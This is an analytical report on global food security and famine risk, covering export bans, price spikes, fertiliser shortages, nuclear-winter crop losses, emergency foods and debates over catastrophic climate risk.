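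Burkholz and Schweitzer also modelled how one country's export cuts cause others. A country that loses part of its harvest first reduces its exports. Its buyers are then short, so they reduce their own exports, and this continues until no country with a shortage has exports left to cut. Suppose country A loses 10 units of grain and normally sells 20 to B, which sells 6 to C. A cuts its sales to B by 10 and feeds its own people as before. B stops its sales to C and is still short by 4, while C is short by 6. A's loss has caused shortages only in B and C. The model leaves out prices and stocks, both of which would soften the result, but it explains why shortages tend to end up in countries that import food and export none.

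Countries can also look for new suppliers, but richer ones do this more successfully. Baum, Laber and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production*, simulated a complete loss of India's rice production, with countries either keeping their usual suppliers or adjusting as they did after past shortages. Adjusting cut the losses of highly developed countries by 14.2% on average and raised those of the least developed by about 5%. The United Arab Emirates and Djibouti both import nearly all their rice, at least three-quarters of it from India. In the simulation, the Emirates bought more from Thailand and Vietnam, but Djibouti found no new supplier. Adjusting made up only about 1% of the world's lost rice, so it mostly moved the shortage from one country to another.

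Losing all of India's rice would be a far larger shock than any drought has caused. When Baum and colleagues simulated the loss of Ukraine's wheat instead, most of the affected countries gained from adjusting, though Tunisia, Libya and Indonesia did not. Trade can relieve a shortage if other exporters have enough grain to spare.

Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10% cut in world exports of wheat, maize and rice would reduce calorie intake by 5% for at least 55 million poor people. Export bans by one or more large producers could reduce the cereal supply of up to 200 million people, 90% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Bans can also hurt the country that imposes them. When Zambia banned maize exports during the 2015–16 El Niño, many poor farmers who had maize to sell lost income.

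### The price spikes of 2007–08, 2010–11 and 2022

Grain prices have spiked three times since 2000, each time by far more than any fall in the world harvest.

| | 2007–08 | 2010–11 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests | Long drought in Australia, but record rice crops | Russia's wheat crop down 34%, a loss of about 3% of the world's wheat | War in Ukraine, heat in India, drought in Europe and the US; world cereal output down about 1% |
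| Stocks | Low, at roughly a fifth of a year's use | Low | About 30% of a year's use, much of it in China |
| Trade policy | India and Vietnam restricted rice exports | Russia banned wheat exports | India restricted wheat and later rice; many others followed |
| Other pressures | Ethanol, growing demand in Asia, a weak dollar | | Costly fuel and fertiliser, blocked Black Sea ports |
| Prices | Rice up 127% and wheat up 114% between 2005 and 2008 | Wheat doubled | Wheat more than 50% above a year earlier at its peak |

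Martin and Anderson estimated how much trade policy contributed to the 2007–08 price spike. They compared each country's domestic price with its border price, since the domestic price falls relative to the border price when a government shields its consumers. They took the average fall across countries, weighted by consumption, as the effect of policy on the world price, assuming that harvests could not respond in time and that buyers everywhere were equally sensitive to price. They attribute 45% of the rise in rice prices between 2005 and 2008, and about 30% of the rise in wheat prices, to trade policy. On that estimate, the price of rice would have risen by roughly 70% instead of 127% if governments had not changed their trade policies.

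This method probably overstates the effect of policy somewhat, because domestic prices can lag behind world prices for other reasons, such as long-term contracts or slow transport. The data on developing countries were also weaker for 2005–08 than for earlier years. But the rice spike is hard to explain without the export bans, because there was no harvest failure.

Roberts and Schlenker doubt that speculators, who are also often blamed, drove the 2007–08 price spike, because traders betting on higher prices would have hoarded grain, but recorded stocks fell for most of the boom.

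The 2010–11 wheat price spike fits the formula better, since stocks were low and a real crop failure started it. But once owners had released some grain from their stocks, a 3% shortfall alone would explain only part of the doubling in price. Weak harvests in other countries and Russia's export ban must account for much of the rest.

In 2022 grain stocks were much higher, but prices still rose. Much of the grain was unavailable to importers because it was in China or in blockaded Ukrainian ports. By the end of the year, wheat prices had fallen to about their pre-war level, partly because a deal had reopened the ports.

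### How bad weather combines with other shocks

Weather, war, costly fuel and export bans hit together in 2022, which makes it hard to tell how much damage each did. Verschuur, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the resilience of global grain supplies*, tried to separate them with a model of trade in the four main crops among 177 countries. Each country has a harvest, some stocks, a demand curve and a cost of shipping grain to every other country. For the harvests, they ran 54 years of past weather through a crop model. They then added three shocks based on events in 2022 and 2023:

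- Ukraine's supply falls to 60% of normal, and it costs more to ship grain to and from Russia and out of Ukraine.
- Fertiliser prices triple, and diesel and pesticide prices double.
- Countries impose the trade bans that they actually imposed in those years.

With all three at once, the median wheat price across the 54 weather years rises by 51.5% and wheat consumption falls by 8.9%. Prices rise by 47.8% for rice, 40.1% for maize and 22.6% for soybeans, and consumption of each falls by 4–5%.

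High input prices do the most damage in most regions, because they affect farmers everywhere and buyers can't avoid them by changing suppliers. The loss of Ukrainian grain has a small effect worldwide because importers can buy elsewhere, but it severely affects some countries. India's ban on rice exports does serious harm in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia.

The model's result for input costs depends heavily on its assumption that farmers pass the whole cost increase on to consumers, even though each country's harvest is fixed for the year. After the harvest, farmers have already paid for fertiliser and will normally sell at the market price. Higher costs would raise prices mainly by leading farmers to use less fertiliser, which shrinks the next harvest. Verschuur and colleagues note that farmers did cut back in 2022–23 and that their model leaves this out. So costly inputs probably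 do cause damage, but later and perhaps less than the model suggests.

The model may also overstate the fall in wheat consumption. The fall implies an elasticity of about 0.17, more than three times the estimate for the four crops together. People do give up wheat more readily than food as a whole, because they can switch to rice or maize. But the model treats each crop separately, so it doesn't count what they eat instead.

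For many crops, the difference between the worst weather year and a typical one is larger than the effect of adding all three other shocks. Verschuur and colleagues measure the damage by the loss of consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from food beyond what they pay for it. In the worst weather year for each crop, the losses total about $260 billion without the other shocks and about $600 billion with all three. This measure gives little weight to the poorest people because it is based on what buyers are willing and able to pay.

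Import dependence has opposite effects in different models. In Verschuur and colleagues' model, countries that import a larger share of their maize suffer less. But Zhu and colleagues, who simulated harvest failures in the main producing countries, found that heavy importers lose the most and that the safest countries include North Korea and Chad, which trade little. Imports protect a country from its own bad harvests but expose it to other countries' export cuts. A country cut off from foreign shocks can still have a famine, as North Korea has.

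### Whether the harvest fails in a poor region or a rich one

None of the three price spikes began with a harvest failure in developing countries. Martin and colleagues used a model of the world economy, linked to household data, to compare such a failure with one in rich countries. In one scenario, farm productivity falls by 25% for a year in South Asia and in eastern and southern Africa, and in the other it falls by the same amount in North America and Europe.

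| | South Asia, eastern and southern Africa | North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| World crop output | −3.3% | −2.9% |
| World food prices | +5.6% | +11.2% |
| Share of the world's people undernourished | +1.95 points | +0.16 points |
| Extra undernourished people | about 160 million | about 13 million |

A crop failure in the poor regions raises hunger about twelve times as much as one in rich countries, even though world output falls by about the same amount and world prices rise only half as far. Most of the difference comes from income. Farmers in South Asia and Africa lose income along with their crops, and real national income falls by 5–5.5% in South Asia and by as much as 8% in eastern Africa. In Bangladesh, the undernourished share of the population rises by 19.5 percentage points. When the failure is in rich countries, farmers there can absorb the loss, and many farmers in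 Latin America and Asia earn more because prices are higher. Hunger still rises in eastern and southern Africa, because farmers there have little capacity to expand production.

The gap is probably smaller in reality, because prices in the model rise too little. With a demand elasticity of 0.05 and no grain drawn from stocks, a 2.9% fall in world output would raise prices by nearly 60%, not the model's 11%. The model lets farmers elsewhere grow more in the same year and lets buyers in the stricken countries switch easily to imports. Martin and colleagues chose this setting to avoid implausibly large price changes. The scenarios also change only farm productivity, so no government responds with an export ban. Since North America and Europe supply so much of the grain that poor countries import, a steep price rise or export bans would do far more harm after a crop failure there.

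The finding that a local crop failure harms poor farmers more than the same loss far away is more reliable, because it depends more on lost income than on world prices. If the failure also destroys livestock and equipment, undernourishment rises by 2.54 points instead of 1.95, and about 0.33 points of that rise remain a year later.

### Blocked grain and costly fertiliser in 2026

Much of the grain being added to world stocks this season is wheat stuck in Russia and Ukraine. In its November forecasts, FAO expects stocks to rise and world cereal trade to fall by roughly 17 million tonnes each.

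Wheat that cannot leave port counts towards R in the price formula only for people living near it. For a country that normally buys that wheat, the effect is the same as a failed harvest. Blocked exports account for only part of the decline in trade, however. FAO expects shipments to fall from every major wheat exporter, so some importers may need less.

Rice is an example of stocks working as they should. FAO expects the world's rice harvest to fall for the first time in four seasons, to less than the amount people use, because of El Niño and falling profits for growers. But farmers and governments entered the season with so much rice in store that reserves should still be the second-largest on record.

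Fertiliser is a slower threat. Factories usually use natural gas to make the ammonia in nitrogen fertiliser, and the Gulf states are large exporters of both gas and fertiliser. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, disrupted those supplies, and FAO expects world production of nitrogen fertiliser to fall in 2026. FAO also compared fertiliser costs with crop prices for maize in Brazil, wheat in the EU, rice in South-East Asia and soybeans in the United States. In all four cases, fertiliser was less affordable than its long-term average by the middle of the year, and it was least affordable from April to June.

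High crop prices would normally encourage farmers to buy expensive fertiliser, but grain is plentiful, so they have less reason to. Farmers who use less fertiliser will harvest smaller crops in 2027, when importers may need the wheat now stuck in Russia and Ukraine.

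## Losses too large for better distribution to make good

If a crop loss is large enough, better distribution can't feed everyone because there is too little food. Globally, that would probably take a crop loss of about 45% a year for five years, or 56% in a single year. These thresholds are many times the world's worst loss since 1961, but they depend heavily on how much animal feed people could eat and whether countries keep trading.

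### Where the threshold lies

Farmers grow about 5,940 kcal of crops per person per day, according to *What happens to the food we grow?*. Animals eat 1,740 of these, biofuels take 810, and 1,320 are lost or wasted. Anthropocene Magazine's *We can feed the world if we reclaim our crops from livestock* (2018) reports that Lancaster University researchers found almost the same total and put average need at 2,353 kcal. If people could eat every crop calorie, production could fall by 60% before the average dropped below need. The real margin is smaller because some grain always spoils and farmers have to keep seed.

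A more realistic estimate starts with the food that reaches shops and households, which is about 3,000 kcal per person per day. With a crop loss of c, people eat

(1 − c) × [P + fA + bB + (1 − f)K] × (1 − w) + stocks.

P is plant food (2,500 kcal), K is animal products (500), A is animal feed (1,740) and B is biofuel crops (810). The shares of feed and biofuel crops diverted to people are f and b, and w is the share of food that shops and households waste, now about a fifth. The formula assumes that pasture shrinks as much as crops do and that meat and milk fall in proportion to feed.

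The table adds one response at a time. The last column gives the crop loss at which average intake reaches 2,100 kcal.

| Response | Food eaten after a normal harvest (kcal per person per day) | Largest loss the world could cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 12.5% |
| Halve waste | 2,700 | 22% |
| Also give people half the feed | 3,260 | 36% |
| Also give people half the biofuel crops | 3,620 | 42% |
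| Also use half the grain stocks over five years | 3,720 | 45% |
| Or use half the grain stocks in one year | 4,120 | 56% |

Stocks account for the difference between the last two rows. The 980 million tonnes in storage would provide about 1,120 kcal per person per day for a year. Half of that, after waste, is 500 kcal a day if the crisis lasts one year and 100 a day if it lasts five.

### How much each assumption matters

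The next table changes one assumption at a time, first to a less favourable value and then to a more favourable one.

| Assumption | Threshold for a one-year loss | Threshold for a five-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 56% | 45% |
| People get none of the feed, or all of it | 48% or 62% | 35% or 52% |
| People get none of the biofuel crops, or all of them | 51% or 60% | 39% or 50% |
| Waste stays at 20%, or ends | 49% or 62% | 38% or 51% |
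| People need 2,330 kcal, or 1,911 | 50% or 61% | 38% or 50% |
| A fifth of stocks are usable, or all of them | 48% or 70% | 43% or 48% |
| All the less favourable values at once | 10% | 4% |
| All the more favourable values at once | 84% | 67% |

Stocks matter most in a short crisis and feed in a long one. The worst case also fairly describes a world that changes nothing in response to a crop failure. In that world, a prolonged loss of about 5% would lower average intake below 2,330 kcal.

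If farmers and refiners released feed and biofuel crops only after six months, the one-year threshold would fall from 56% to 49%.

Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* gives a lower ceiling. It reports that the world's croplands produce enough calories for 14.5 billion people. With 8.3 billion alive, better distribution could make good a 43% loss if people ate every crop calorie. The estimate probably allows more than 2,100 kcal per person a day, in which case the ceiling at 2,100 kcal would be higher.

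According to Project Drawdown, crop production rose 24% between 2010 and 2020, but the calories available as food rose only 17%, because more of the harvest went to animals and fuel. Using crops this way is inefficient in normal years, but it leaves more to redirect to people in a crisis. Most of the crops that could be redirected are in a few rich farming countries. People eat 84% of India's crop calories directly, compared with 23% of those grown in the United States. All the thresholds above assume that food moves freely from countries like the United States to wherever people need it.

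### Nuclear winter

Only a few kinds of disaster could cause losses near the threshold, and researchers have studied nuclear war in the most detail. Soot from firestorms in bombed cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams (Tg, or millions of tonnes), would affect food supplies. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

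Xia and colleagues ran a climate model for each amount of soot and used its temperatures, rainfall and sunlight in a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A separate model estimated fish catches. The air over cropland cooled by at most 1.5°C with 5 Tg and 14.8°C with 150 Tg. Average crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg, by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by about 90% in the worst years with 150 Tg.

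They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year if people had eaten all stored food in the first and international trade had stopped. They assumed that each country would give 1,911 kcal a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. The table shows their results when half the animal feed goes to people. The third column, calculated from their figures, gives average intake if the whole world shared its food equally and still wasted a fifth of it.

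| Soot | Weapons used | Intake with equal sharing worldwide (kcal per day) | People without food if trade stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 2,620 | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 2,180 | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 (larger) | 1,910 | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 (larger still) | 1,660 | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 1,460 | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 530 | 5.3 billion |

After the smallest war, the world would have more food for people than before, because half the livestock feed would go to them. The 255 million people who starved would do so because trade had stopped. Xia and colleagues estimate that even without a war, 5% of people, about 350 million, would have had no food in 2010 if each country had lived on its own harvest. In the 16 Tg case there would also be enough food for everyone, but nearly a billion people would go without.

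Food supply starts to become the binding constraint when a nuclear war puts about 27 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, though people could raise that threshold. Xia and colleagues found that even with 47 Tg, which could cut crops by up to half, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across borders. Depending on how people respond, the number who starve after such a war could therefore range from almost none to 2.5 billion.

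With 150 Tg of soot, no way of sharing the food could save everyone. Equal shares would give each person 530 kcal a day, less than half of what a body uses at rest, and nearly everyone would die. If countries pooled their food and gave 1,911 kcal a day to as many people as possible, they could feed about 28% of the population, roughly half a billion more people than the 20% who would be fed if trade stopped.

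### What could make the toll higher or lower

The amount of soot is the most disputed input. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues' estimates with those of Jon Reisner's team, which expects cities to produce less soot, the soot to spread less, and the effects on the climate to be milder. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be. If Reisner's team is right, better distribution might cover the loss from even a large war.

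Other uncertainties could raise the toll. Xia and colleagues used one climate model and one crop model, and at 5 Tg their crop model showed smaller losses than the average of six others. They left out stronger ultraviolet light, killing frosts and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. They also left out any adaptation by farmers, which would lower the toll.

An industrial collapse, for instance after attacks on electricity grids, could cut harvests even without any cooling. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* estimates that staple crop harvests could fall by up to 48%, and *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) estimates up to 40%. Both figures are close to the five-year threshold, and the collapse would also stop many of the trucks and ships that could distribute the remaining food.

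Wescombe and colleagues also warn that a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north could eliminate half the area suitable for wheat and maize. Reserves would be of little use against a loss lasting generations, so farmers would have to move crops or grow different ones.

Volcanic winters should be shorter than nuclear ones, because soot from burning cities rises higher than volcanic particles and stays up longer. Food stocks are therefore more useful after an eruption. Xia and colleagues note that the cooling after Tambora in 1815 was smaller than in any of their nuclear scenarios. Even so, farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously refused. Since 5 Tg of soot cuts crops by 7%, a repeat of Tambora would probably reduce the world's crops by much less than the threshold, although people who could not afford the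 higher prices could still starve. An eruption would have to be far larger to make supply the binding constraint worldwide.

### Prices in a long shock

Xia and colleagues' model has no prices, so nobody in it plants more land or saves grain because food has become expensive. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, modelled how farmers, consumers and grain owners would respond over several years. They found that these responses would make consumption fall less than in earlier estimates, but cereal prices could still rise more than tenfold in several scenarios.

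A shortage of only about 11% could raise grain prices tenfold if the elasticity of demand stayed at 0.05, the estimate for ordinary years. People would probably cut their consumption more sharply at such high prices, but many could not pay them at all. The grain in a 2,100 kcal diet costs about 15 cents a day at $250 a tonne and $1.50 at ten times that price, which is as much as some of the poorest people have to live on at market exchange rates.

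Hinge and colleagues' results were sensitive to how fast farmers could expand cropland, how much yields varied from year to year and how much grain was in store at the start. Expectations also mattered a great deal, because misjudging the size of the shock in either direction made people worse off. Underestimating it did more harm than overestimating it.

The threshold calculation helps explain why too much optimism about the next harvest is worse than too much pessimism. Suppose crops fall by 45% for five years, but everyone expects the next harvest to be normal. People go on feeding animals, making biofuel and wasting a fifth of their food. The harvest then provides only 1,320 kcal per person per day, and covering the shortfall from stocks would use up half the world's reserves in about seven months. With prompt changes to feed, biofuel and waste, the same reserves would last all five years.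 Too much pessimism leads owners to hold grain back while people go hungry, as rice traders did in Bangladesh in 1974, but the grain still exists.

Good forecasts would therefore save lives without adding any food. But they would be hardest to make in the first months, when decisions about livestock and food stocks matter most.

### How trade could fall apart

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how trade would change rather than assuming that it would stop or continue as normal. They took the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and cut each country's exports to every customer by the same percentage as its yields fell.

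With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports. The cooling is worst at high northern latitudes, where several of the largest exporters are. Russia, Canada and the United States lose so much wheat that Australia becomes the last major exporter, and if it also stopped exporting, the wheat trade would effectively end. Maize imports nearly vanish across the Northern Hemisphere. Rice imports fall less, by 30–50% in most countries, because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm.

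Jehn and colleagues also simulated a worldwide loss of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides that cut wheat yields by a similar amount. Most countries lost only 25–50% of their imports in that scenario, because the damage was spread more evenly. In the nuclear case, removing the warring countries from the trade network changed total imports very little, because the cold had already caused most of the losses.

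Exports would probably fall by more than the model assumes. Suppose a country grows 100 units of grain, uses 60 and exports 40. After a 30% loss, the model cuts both by 30%, so the country keeps 42 and exports 28. A government that fed its own people first would keep 60 and export 10, a 75% cut in exports. On the other hand, the model does not let importers find new suppliers, as richer ones often can.

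### Emergency foods

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, asked how many people the world could feed after a 150 Tg war if it also produced food in new ways. They considered five:

- **Cold-tolerant crops.** Farmers in the tropics would switch to potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed, which would raise the worst year's harvest from 11% to 17% of normal.
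- **Seaweed.** It grows in cold, dim water, though iodine and poor digestibility limit it to about a tenth of a person's calories.
- **Sugar from plant fibre.** Paper mills and similar factories would break down wood and straw into sugar.
- **Protein from natural gas.** Factories would grow edible bacteria on methane.
- **Greenhouses.** Simple plastic covers would warm 190 million hectares, an area about the size of Mexico.

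The model calculated how much of each food to store or eat in each month over ten years. In the scenario without trade, it did this separately for each country. The table shows the share of the world's population that could get 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month.

| Measures taken | Trade stops | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; biofuel crops and feed go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
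| Also ration stocks and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also produce the five emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

With no measures and no trade, the share was 15%. In the second row, it was 51% without trade or emergency foods. Trade alone added 18 percentage points, emergency foods alone added 17, and the two together added 58, which brought the share to 109%. The combined gain is much larger than the sum of the separate gains because the new food often comes from places that can't eat it all, such as countries with long coastlines. Production and distribution are both binding constraints here, and relaxing one makes relaxing the other more valuable.

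These results describe what is physically possible. Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case and leave out damaged power grids, continued fighting, economic collapse and the loss of trade in seed and fertiliser. All but one of the researchers worked for ALLFED, which promotes research into emergency foods.

A serious objection is that the new foods may arrive too late. The model assumes that people start building seaweed farms within a month and greenhouses within two, and that the new crops raise harvests after ten months. The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times 2016 production, and workers would have to dry the seaweed in cold, damp weather. In the model, the new foods arrived too late to prevent starvation in the first six months in Nigeria, which had small stocks and a late growing season. Rivers and colleagues estimate that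 spending $30–300 million on research and pilot plants before a disaster would make a reasonably successful expansion possible. That is cheap for what it might achieve, but nobody has tested any of these foods on this scale.

Cooperation may be harder than the engineering, since governments have banned exports after much smaller shocks. Rivers and colleagues think governments would have to agree beforehand to keep trading. They also expect countries would be more willing to export if they knew they could produce emergency food, which is another way production could improve distribution.

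### Who survives when there is too little

Even when production is the binding constraint, how people divide the food can change the death toll by billions. If crops fell by 60% for five years, well past the threshold, the world would have about 1,550 kcal per person per day under the starting-case assumptions, which also apply to the first three rows below.

| How the world divides its food | Result | People without enough to survive |
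|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Everyone gets 1,550 kcal | Uncertain, but probably a minority |
| 2,100 kcal for as many as possible | 74% of people eat enough | 2.2 billion |
| The richest half eat as they do now, and the rest share what is left | The poorer half get 700 kcal each | 4.2 billion |
| Those who can pay eat as they do now, and animals and refineries keep their share of crops | 44% of people eat enough | 4.7 billion |

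The first row is uncertain because people can live on 1,550 kcal a day for a while. In a 1944–45 experiment at the University of Minnesota, 36 healthy men ate about 1,600 kcal a day for six months. They lost about a quarter of their weight, and all survived. Children, sick people and farm workers would do worse, and five years is much longer than six months. Still, equal shares would probably save far more people than any other arrangement in the table.

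Equal sharing cannot keep everyone alive if the loss is large enough. By Xia and colleagues' figures, a body at rest needs about 1,145 kcal a day on average. With the same assumptions, equal shares would fall below that at a five-year loss of about 71%, and the world could then save some people only by letting others starve. The practical limit is lower, because people doing farm work need more food than people at rest.

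Britain during the Second World War is an encouraging example of sharing scarce food. Farmers switched from livestock to staple crops and gave milk priority over meat, while the government rationed food and controlled prices. According to Rivers and colleagues, rationing gave the poorest people better access to food than they had before the war. But Britain had a working government and kept importing food, and rationing within one country does not help people in another. ALLFED warns that richer countries and people could hoard food after a global disaster and price out the poor.

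After a 60% loss, extra production would also save many lives. Each additional 1% of a normal harvest could feed about 140 million more people at 2,100 kcal a day, if it reached them.

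## What the evidence implies for estimates of catastrophic risk

A nuclear winter could starve billions of people, but most researchers who have put numbers on greenhouse warming think it very unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale. Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets one threshold at the loss of 10% of the world's population, about 830 million people today, and a higher one at 25%, about 2.1 billion. China's Great Leap famine killed about 1.2% of the world's population at the time. An existential catastrophe would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

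### Who has estimated the risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in 1,000 over the next century. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he explains that this figure mostly allows for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. He knows of no effect of warming that could plausibly end civilisation, and thinks farmers could probably adapt to changes that take decades. But countries had nuclear weapons for nearly 40 years before scientists discovered nuclear winter, and Ord thinks an unprecedented change to the climate could also have effects that nobody has foreseen.

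Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, could not get the risk of extinction from warming's direct effects above one in 100,000, counting only mechanisms that can be described. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, mainly from war between great powers, is also about one in 100,000, and is hard to raise above one in 1,000. The most likely route to such a war starts with crop damage that causes civil conflict, which then draws in other states. Halstead warns that numbers like these can look more precise than they are.

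Wescombe and colleagues' figures are much higher. They cite forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of three events: a large eruption that changes the climate, a nuclear war, and a collapse of the warm Atlantic currents. If the three were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 27%. But greenhouse gases cause neither eruptions nor nuclear wars, and any of these events could happen without killing a tenth of humanity. Wescombe and colleagues are concerned with shortages that overwhelm governments and companies, and a loss of 5–10% of the world's food can be enough to start one. Most of their figures could therefore be consistent with Halstead's.

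None of these researchers estimates the chance of a famine that kills ten million people. Such a famine would be the worst since the early 1960s but would barely change an estimate of existential risk.

### The reassuring argument

The case for thinking that climate change will not cause a catastrophic famine has three premises:

1. Recent famines had political causes, not climatic ones.
2. The world grows far more food per person than people need.
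3. Warming slows the growth of yields but does not reverse it.

Halstead and 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* rely mostly on the third premise. 80,000 Hours concludes that climate change, even counting its indirect effects, is less than a tenth as likely as nuclear war or pandemics to cause extinction. Each premise is roughly right about the past few decades, but critics mostly doubt that it will hold in worse conditions.

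### How much a short record can show

The evidence for the first premise is that drought set off no great famine after the 1980s, according to de Waal and Bell. That makes about 37 years without one, from 1990 to 2026. If the yearly chance of such a famine is p, the chance of none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p consistent with the record at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 37 years, this upper limit is about 8% a year, or roughly eight such famines a century.

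The true rate could be far lower, but 37 years without a drought famine are too few to establish that, because at 2% a year a run that long would occur nearly half the time. The rate has fallen, though. De Waal and Bell count 16 famines triggered by natural causes between 1870 and the end of the 1980s, or about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of 37 years without a drought famine would be less than 1%.

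The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- **The chance is the same every year.** Rising incomes have probably lowered it, while warming and cuts to aid push it up.
- **Years are independent.** Droughts can last several years and El Niño can cause them in several countries at once, so a quiet period could end with more than one famine.
- **Researchers have classified every famine correctly.** If Somalia's 2011–12 famine counts as a drought famine, the best estimate becomes about 3% a year and the upper limit about 13%.
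- **Nobody chose the category because it was quiet.** Someone who searches the record for a kind of famine that has stopped will always find a long gap.

The record is even weaker evidence about the largest famines. No famine has killed 10% of humanity in the 156 years since 1870. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a chance of up to 1.9% a year, or about 85% per century. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, because the food supply is so large.

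Ord uses a much longer record, the roughly 2,000 centuries that humans have survived natural hazards, to put the natural risk of extinction below about one in 2,000 per century. This estimate does not cover warming, which may be happening faster than ever before. It also provides little evidence about famine, since eruptions could have killed a tenth of humanity several times without causing extinction.

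### Whether the food margin would survive several shocks

The margin in the second premise is large only if the world responds well. With a good response, the world could cover a five-year crop loss of about 45%, compared with only 12.5% if nothing changed.

Kemp and colleagues worry most about several systems failing together. Suppose a drought cuts world crops by 10% and a shortage of fuel and fertiliser cuts what remains by 20%. The combined loss is 28%, which the world could cover if countries cooperated but not if they failed to respond. They also describe "latent risk", meaning damage that is manageable in normal times but dire after a war or pandemic.

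Independent shocks rarely coincide. If two kinds of disaster each start once in 100 years and last three years, they overlap about once in 1,700 years. If the first makes the second ten times more likely while it lasts, they overlap about once in 300 years. The links between shocks therefore matter more than the frequency of either one. War, costly fertiliser and export bans were linked in 2022. The evidence on harvests is less clear. Food Security Portal's *Will extreme weather lead to multiple breadbasket failures* reports research suggesting that warming will make harvests more variable and more closely correlated between regions. However, Gaupp and colleagues found no significant change in the links between regions' weather up to 2012.

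Governments may also hoard food. The export bans of 2007–08 and 2022 raised prices without causing a great famine, which is somewhat reassuring, but harvests in those years were close to normal. The nuclear war scenarios are a harsher test, since even the smallest war in them would starve 255 million people if trade stopped.

In a longer crisis, cooperation would have to last for years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord finds Covid-19 discouraging in this respect, because people united against a common threat for only a few months before dividing along national and political lines. The second premise is therefore true of the amount of food, but we can infer little from it about who would get that food.

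### Whether warming could reverse the growth of yields

Halstead cites a review of projections in which average food consumption per person is higher in the future than today, even with 4°C of warming. Halstead estimates that current policies will most likely lead to 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) reports that income per head more than doubles by 2100 in most countries, even in the most economically pessimistic of the standard scenarios. Higher incomes would help people buy food when harvests fail.

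Kemp and colleagues reply with projections that the yearly chance of maize production losses above 10% in the four leading regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They say these regions grow 87% of the world's maize, but that figure is almost certainly their share of exports, since the nine largest breadbaskets together grow only about 56%. Losses in 86% of years would also amount to a lower normal harvest rather than a series of shocks, so farmers would have time to plant something else, though the harvest would still be smaller than without the warming.

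The two sides also disagree about how hot the world could get. Burgess and colleagues say that Kemp and colleagues used an implausible high-emission scenario. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues accept that such emissions look unlikely, but say the world could still get as hot as in that scenario if the climate responds more strongly than expected or emissions continue for longer.

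Climate sensitivity is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Ord reports that the UN's climate panel has narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowers the risk of extreme warming. Kemp and colleagues take from the same assessment an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with a likely range that ends at 4°C. *Extinction of the human species* agrees that the narrower range makes catastrophe less likely but notes that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks are still very uncertain.

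A collapse of the Atlantic currents is a more serious challenge, because it could shrink the world's farmland faster than farmers can adapt. Halstead gives a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C of warming, says models probably understate the risk, and expects a collapse to weaken monsoons in India and West Africa. Wescombe and colleagues cite a chance above 10% this century. If the higher figure is right, there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the third premise fails for a large part of the world's wheat and maize.

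The premise also describes a world average. Halstead expects some people in poor countries to be worse off than today, and they already spend the largest share of their income on food. The premise depends on continued investment in farming too, and productivity growth has already slowed.

### Whether five small risks add up

Kemp and colleagues argue that small risks add up. They list five layers where disaster could occur: emissions, the climate's response, its impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

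The arithmetic is right only if failure in one layer is enough to cause catastrophe. Very high emissions kill nobody unless the climate responds, and social fragility leads to catastrophe only if there is a shock. If all five layers had to fail, each independently and with a 1% chance, the probability would be one in ten billion. The real situation lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured how strongly the layers depend on one another. The 99% figure is also an illustration, not an estimate.

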